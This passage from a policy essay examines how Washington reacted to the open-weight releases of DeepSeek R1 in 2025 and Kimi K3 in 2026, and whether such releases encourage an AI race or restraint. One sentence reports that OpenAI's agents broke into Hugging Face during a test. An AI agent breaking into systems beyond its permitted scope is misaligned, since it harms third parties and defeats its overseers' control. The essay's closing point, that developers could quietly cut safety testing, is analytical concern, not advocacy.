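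Open releases can support the case for racing far better than the case for restraint, because they can show that the leader has too little room to slow down but not that it has enough. A rival's published model sets a minimum for its capability and therefore a maximum for the leader's advantage. If the best Chinese open model is seven months behind the best American internal one, the American lead is at most seven months and could be much less.

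### DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later its free app topped Apple's American download chart, and Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars of market value in a day. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and also said a cheaper way of building AI would be good.

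Amodei argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's earlier V3 model roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older. In his view, DeepSeek was following the normal fall in costs and had not overtaken anyone. He still concluded that export controls on chips mattered more than ever for protecting the American lead.

Others wanted bans. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit trade with China in AI technology and American investment in Chinese AI. Texas banned DeepSeek from government devices at the end of January, and two members of the House proposed a similar federal ban in February. These measures addressed spying and dependence on China, and none would have limited American development.

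Altman's response came closest to the behaviour in the race models. He praised R1, said OpenAI would bring forward some releases and later acknowledged that its lead would be smaller than in previous years. OpenAI released o3-mini four days after his first comments, but he had said earlier in January that it would be out in a couple of weeks, so R1 may have had little or no effect on the date.

The Trump administration had also set its AI policy before the panic over R1 began. Trump cancelled his predecessor's main AI safety order on the day DeepSeek released R1, and signed an order to remove barriers to American AI leadership three days later. R1 gave supporters of that policy a new argument, but it can't have been the original reason for the policy.

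### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Kimi K3 prompted a similar argument among people who had much more test evidence. Chan wrote that K3 had surprised many in Washington and Silicon Valley because it suggested the gap was much smaller than they had thought. Many had expected China to need months, or more than a year, to match Anthropic's Mythos, but he thought a Chinese model at that level might now be "around the corner". The joint British and American study a week earlier had found that K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, the skill Mythos was best known for, but this did little to calm the discussion.

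Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, the Commerce Department investigated Chinese companies' use of American chips, and the administration was reportedly considering restrictions on foreign open models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). But David Sacks, the former White House chief adviser on AI, said that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that the United States would keep winning if it avoided unnecessary rules.

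Sacks was confident in the American lead and gave it as a reason to leave companies alone, which fits poorly with the view that a visible lead leaves room to slow down. A lead makes restraint easier, but a government must also want to slow down.

Commercial interests also shaped the debate. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* noted that the two companies were warning officials about powerful open-weight models, and that sellers of closed models would benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for testing new models. On the other side, 179 start-ups that benefit from cheap models signed a letter opposing a ban.

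Some people wanted faster work on American open models instead of restrictions on Chinese ones. Thorbecke argued in *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI* that open models were becoming essential to AI leadership and that the United States was falling behind in them. A commentary reposted by ChinaTechNews as *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) warned that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage while everyone else kept using the models, and would undo progress in the safety talks with Beijing. On this view, punishing China for publishing a model would remove some of the trust that publishing it might have created.

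Most of these reactions, including Bessent's threat, the start-ups' letter and the White House's accusation of copying, came in the 11 days between K3's launch and the release of its weights. Washington was responding to a service, test scores and Moonshot's promise to make the model free to download. Publishing the weights may have done more to raise fears that K3 would spread than to inform officials about its abilities.

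*Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who said that the United States feared losing its technological monopoly and that a ban would not stop China's progress. Beijing could also object that American officials can download China's best models while the best American ones stay closed, and that China's openness had led to threats of sanctions. A Chinese official who reasoned that way would have little reason to support further releases as a gesture of goodwill. The export rules that Beijing proposed in October would give it a way to restrict such releases.

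### Why two episodes cannot settle the cause

Neither R1 nor K3 led the United States to limit its own development, and both led to demands to go faster or to keep Chinese models out. The race models predict this response when a leader discovers a close rival, but one might also expect it from an American government that already wanted to win, whatever China published.

Other events affected the K3 debate. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which alarmed people about AI hacking in general. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public and had reason to worry about cheap competitors. Two months after the threats of sanctions, American and Chinese officials agreed to hold formal talks on AI. K3 may have made the talks more urgent by showing that China was a serious rival, or the two governments may have agreed to them despite it.

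Neither side had agreed to hold back during these episodes, so American officials and companies were also responding to a rival's strength with no promise to check it against. A government that had signed an agreement might respond differently to the same model, because a score below the agreed ceiling would be mildly reassuring.

Comparing similar Chinese models that companies released in different ways would provide better evidence. If a closed model with K3's scores had caused the same alarm, the open weights would not have been the cause of that alarm. Records from American developers would also help, particularly if they showed whether developers shortened safety testing after R1 or K3 appeared. In the race models, a visible rival causes harm by leading developers to cut safety testing, and a company could cut several weeks of testing without anyone outside knowing.
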